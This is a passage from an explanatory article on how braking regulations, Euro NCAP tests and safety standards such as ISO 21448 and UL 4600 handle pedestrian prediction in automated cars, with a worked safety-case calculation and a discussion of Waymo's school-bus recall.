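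These limits apply only when one clearly visible pedestrian crosses at right angles at no more than 5 km/h, in at least 2,000 lux of daylight, with no other objects close by. In other conditions, the manufacturer must show that the system doesn't switch off or change its strategy without good reason, but no fixed limit on impact speed applies. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* reproduces the English text as a draft national rule, and that text states that the regulation "cannot cover all the traffic conditions". Germany has proposed work on pedestrian braking at night, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and a new UN working group on emergency braking held its first session in April 2026.

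Regulation 152 applies only to cars that have AEB. *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) makes pedestrian AEB compulsory, and since July 2026 the requirement has covered every new car and van sold in the EU.

Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, goes further than the UN minimum. Its ratings are voluntary, according to ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026), and it awards points instead of a pass or fail. Under the protocol it used until 2025, crossing tests ran at 10 to 60 km/h. For the 2026 to 2028 protocols, MathWorks, which sells simulation software for the tests, lists four pedestrian scenarios that run both by day and by night: an adult crossing from the near side, an adult crossing from the far side, an adult walking along the road, and a child emerging from behind an obstruction.

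The new Euro NCAP method also checks whether a car can handle variations in test conditions. The manufacturer predicts how the car will perform, and a laboratory checks some of those predictions. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) groups the variations for frontal collisions under speed, starting position, roadside clutter, obstruction and glare. In one variation, an adult pedestrian crosses at 8 km/h. The variations make it harder to tune a car to a handful of known tests, but none of the five headings covers a pedestrian who hesitates or turns back.

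### What a dummy can't test

The US crossing tests require little prediction. The adult dummy starts 4 metres to the right of the middle of the car's path and must reach a steady speed within 1.5 metres. At 60 km/h, a car with the 0.3-second delay and 8 m/s² braking used in earlier examples must act at least 1.3 seconds before it would reach the dummy. By then the dummy has been moving in a straight line for at least 1.5 seconds, so a constant velocity model predicts its path almost perfectly.

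The hidden child is a harder test, but mainly of detection, because the child never changes speed or direction. With the parked cars in the closest position the rule allows, the child comes into view about 2.3 metres from the middle of the path. At 50 km/h, that is 1.7 seconds before impact, and the car must start braking no later than 1.2 seconds before impact. This leaves the system about half a second to recognise the child and decide to brake.

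The rule also does not test for needless braking near pedestrians. In its two false-activation tests, a car travels at 80 km/h, over a steel plate in one and between two parked cars in the other, and automatic emergency braking must add less than 0.25 g of braking. A system that braked hard for everyone at a kerb could therefore pass the whole standard. A system that assumed people standing at a kerb would never move could also pass, because the only stationary dummy in the tests is already in the car's path.

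Even a realistic test would give only limited information about the predictor, because slow driving can make up for a bad forecast. Regulators also have good reasons not to set a maximum ADE. A cautious planner needs less accuracy than a fast one, some end-to-end systems output no pedestrian forecast to score, and an ADE limit would reward the averaging that hides missed crossings. A limit on missed crossings would be more useful, but it requires defining a missed crossing and recording enough examples to measure the rate.

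### Rules for driverless cars

In the United States, companies certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and no federal standard yet tests how well an automated system drives. Companies must report crashes, and some states, including California, require permits. The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned NHTSA rulemaking that would first seek public comment on how to assess automated driving. NHTSA expects this to lead to repeatable tests of specific driving abilities. It is also removing requirements written for human drivers. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports a proposal to drop the brake pedal from highly automated cars.

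UN Regulation 157, the rule already in force for automated driving, covers lane keeping on motorway-type roads where pedestrians are not allowed. A car driven by such a system must still avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. In January 2026, a UN working group approved a much broader regulation on automated driving and sent it for a vote in June. It would require a safety management system, a safety case, tests and monitoring in service. UN regulations take at least six months to enter into force after a vote, so this one is not yet binding.

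Regulation 152 allows the manufacturer to suspend AEB while automated driving controls the car's speed, provided that the car can avoid collisions at least as well without it. Uber's test car in Tempe, whose built-in AEB was inactive while the computer was driving, probably would not have met that condition.

EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 has set approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The manufacturer must assess hazards, test the vehicle in scenarios, show that any simulation is credible and report on safety in service. The regulation also gives an indicative figure for acceptable risk, one death per 10 million hours of operation, but a manufacturer may justify another measure. The figure covers all deaths, not only those of pedestrians, and at an average of 20 mph it equals one death per 200 million miles.

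In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles to ensure that self-driving cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. Developers can't turn the "careful and competent" standard directly into a crash rate, because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover.

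China allows highly automated cars through a pilot scheme that four ministries set up in November 2023, and robotaxis operate under local permits. Its 2024 national standard on automated driving, GB/T 44721, is voluntary, but a mandatory standard went out for consultation in early 2026.

Like the braking rules, these regimes set no limit on prediction error. But the European and planned UN rules require a manufacturer to explain why its system is safe, and a regulator reviewing that explanation could ask about the predictor.

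### What the engineering standards require of a predictor

Four standards help developers prepare such an explanation. They are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The table shows how each applies to the woman at the kerb.

| Standard | Problem it addresses | Example | Evidence it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Faults in electronics and software | A memory error corrupts the network, so the forecast is wrong or late | Fault analysis, checks on memory and timing, a safe response |
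| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards without a fault | The network works as designed and forecasts that she will stay, but she steps out | A search for conditions that trigger bad forecasts, and a case that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Errors specific to AI | The training data contain too few people stepping out | Safety requirements for the model and its data, tests against them, monitoring in use |
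| UL 4600 (2023 edition) | Gaps in the overall safety argument | Nobody considered a person who stands still and then moves | A complete safety case, independent assessment, measures of safety in service |

ISO 26262 rates each hazard by how severe it is, how often people are exposed to it and how easily a driver could control the outcome. For the highest rating, it sets a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. Suppose one pedestrian an hour steps into a car's path, and the car's predictor misses one in 10,000 of them. Wrong forecasts would then be 10,000 times as frequent as hardware failures at the target rate, even with every computer working correctly. Evidence from ISO 26262 alone therefore leaves out most of the risk from prediction.

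ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and directs developers to reduce the risk from known hazards and look for unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800 adds detail about machine learning. For example, a developer might specify how many kerb crossings the dataset must contain, how many should involve children and how many should happen at night, but the standard doesn't supply these numbers. UL 4600 doesn't set a pass mark either, but it lists many hazards and pitfalls for developers to consider, and they must explain why any they leave out do not apply.

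### A safety case for one hazard

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose a company wants to show that its car, travelling at up to 50 km/h on dry city streets, will slow for pedestrians who step off the kerb in plain view. The figures below are illustrative, and a real company would have to defend each one.

The argument starts with an acceptable rate of harm. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers injure one pedestrian per 2.9 million miles. The company might commit to a tenth of that rate, or one per 29 million miles. Choosing the rate is a decision about values, and engineers shouldn't make it alone.

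The company then assigns half of this allowance to cases where a pedestrian enters the road from the kerb in view, and keeps the rest for hidden pedestrians, turning cars and other dangers. It assigns 20% of the kerb allowance to prediction and 80% to detection, tracking, planning and braking. The limit for injuries caused by prediction is therefore one per 290 million miles.

To turn this into a requirement on the predictor, the company needs two more numbers. One is how often a pedestrian enters from the kerb and would be hit if the car did not slow, say once per 1,000 miles. The other is how often a missed crossing leads to an injury. Suppose an independent emergency brake prevents injury in nine out of ten crossings that the main predictor misses. If $H$ is the acceptable injury rate per mile, $a$ and $b$ are the two shares, $E$ is the number of dangerous entries per mile and $h$ is the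 chance that a miss injures someone, the permitted miss rate is

$$m = \frac{H\,a\,b}{E\,h} = \frac{\frac{1}{29{,}000{,}000}\times 0.5\times 0.2}{\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times 0.1} = \frac{1}{29{,}000}.$$

The predictor misses a crossing if, at the last moment when braking could still stop the car in time (1.2 seconds before it would reach the pedestrian), the predicted probability that she will enter the car's path is too low for the planner to brake. If she is still standing at that moment, braking once she steps out would be too late, so her crossing counts as missed unless earlier forecasts had already slowed the car enough for it to stop.

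The requirement also needs a limit on false alarms, because a predictor that always predicts crossing will never miss a pedestrian who crosses. Herman and colleagues consider a 2.5% false-positive rate suitable for forecasts 1 second ahead, and that would be a reasonable starting point.

The company needs about 87,000 separate dangerous crossings without a miss to show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is at most 1 in 29,000, by the rule of three. At one such crossing per 1,000 miles, recording that many would take 87 million miles, or about five months of driving for a fleet the size of Waymo's in early 2026. A large operator could readily collect this much data, though it is far more than any public pedestrian dataset contains.

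| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dangerous entry per 1,000 miles | Counts from the fleet's recordings | The new area resembles the old one | Near schools, entries are ten times as common, so the permitted miss rate falls to 1 in 290,000 |
| No more than 1 in 29,000 missed | 87,000 crossings without a miss | The crossings are independent and the developers never trained on them | The detector overlooked some pedestrians, so the test set doesn't include them |
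| The planner acts on a correct forecast | Closed-loop tests and track tests | Simulated pedestrians react realistically | Another feature delays the braking, as Uber's did |
| The car can stop from 1.2 seconds away | Measured delays and braking distances | Dry road, sound tyres | On a slippery road it needs 2.0 seconds |
| The emergency brake prevents nine in ten injuries | Tests on crossings that the predictor missed | The brake doesn't share the predictor's weakness | Both assume that a person standing still will stay there |

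A predictor can also meet an overall limit while putting one group at high risk. If children make up 1% of the crossings, the predictor could still meet the requirement while missing one child in 500, which is 58 times the permitted rate. The company should set separate limits for children and for any other group or condition where forecasts are known to be worse.

### Paperwork and wishful thinking

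Critics object that people can end up writing a safety case just to get approval. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, and all 14 people on board died, although the aircraft had a recently completed safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, concluded that the safety case had missed the key dangers. Many of those involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway and treated the safety case as paperwork.

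Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, makes a related criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She argues that they should try to show that it is unsafe.

This could easily happen in the worked example. Suppose the predictor can't meet the limit of 1 in 29,000. A manager might raise the share for prediction from 20% to 40%, and an optimistic engineer might assume that the emergency brake prevents 19 injuries out of 20 instead of nine out of ten. Each change looks modest, but together they loosen the limit fourfold, to 1 in 7,250, without any improvement to the car.

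Defenders of safety cases accept much of this criticism and argue that the cases should be improved. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter ones, written by people who know the system, and suggested calling them "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby propose that safety case writers search for "defeaters", or reasons why the argument might fail, and record how they dealt with each one. UL 4600 requires an independent assessment, although an assessor paid by the developer may be reluctant to raise problems.

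Leveson's criticism is the stronger one for pedestrian prediction, because developers can choose so many of the numbers. The most useful protection would be to fix the shares, the definition of a miss and the conditions that would defeat the safety case before anyone sees the test results. An outside team should then try to find crossings that the predictor misses. Unlike an ADE score alone, even a flawed safety case states its assumptions so that critics can challenge them.

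### Monitoring and updates after release

Some assumptions can fail only after release, for example because a new school opens or people learn that the cars always give way, so the company has to keep counting misses. A fleet that drives 17 million miles a month would encounter about 17,000 dangerous entries, and the requirement in the example would allow an average of 0.6 misses among them. If the predictor met that limit, three or more misses in a month would happen only about 2% of the time, so three would be a sensible threshold for investigating. The car's software must also record crossings that ended harmlessly, because most misses won't cause a crash.

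Developers have to revisit the safety case each time they update the predictor. Engineers can replay the recorded crossings through the new version within days, which is much faster than waiting for crashes. But the pedestrians in those recordings were reacting to cars running the old software, and any crossings that engineers used to fix the predictor can no longer serve as an independent test. A careful developer would also run closed-loop tests, replay every known failure and try the update on a small part of the fleet before releasing it to the rest.

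A dispute over how Waymo's cars behave near school buses shows why a fix needs its own evidence. In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because they could pass a stopped school bus with flashing red lights after first slowing or stopping. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo had finished installing its software remedy by mid-November 2025.

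On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall fix had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA will also look at what caused the incidents, which might be prediction, how the software recognises a bus's signals, or its rules for when to start moving again.

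The remedy didn't eliminate the violations, but it may have made them less frequent. Waymo's fleet has probably driven more miles since mid-November 2025 than in all the years before, so most violations could have happened after the remedy even if the rate had dropped. A fair test would compare violations per encounter with a stopped bus before and after the remedy, in the same cities and during school terms. To show with 95% confidence that its cars pass no more than one stopped bus in 10,000, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters without a violation.
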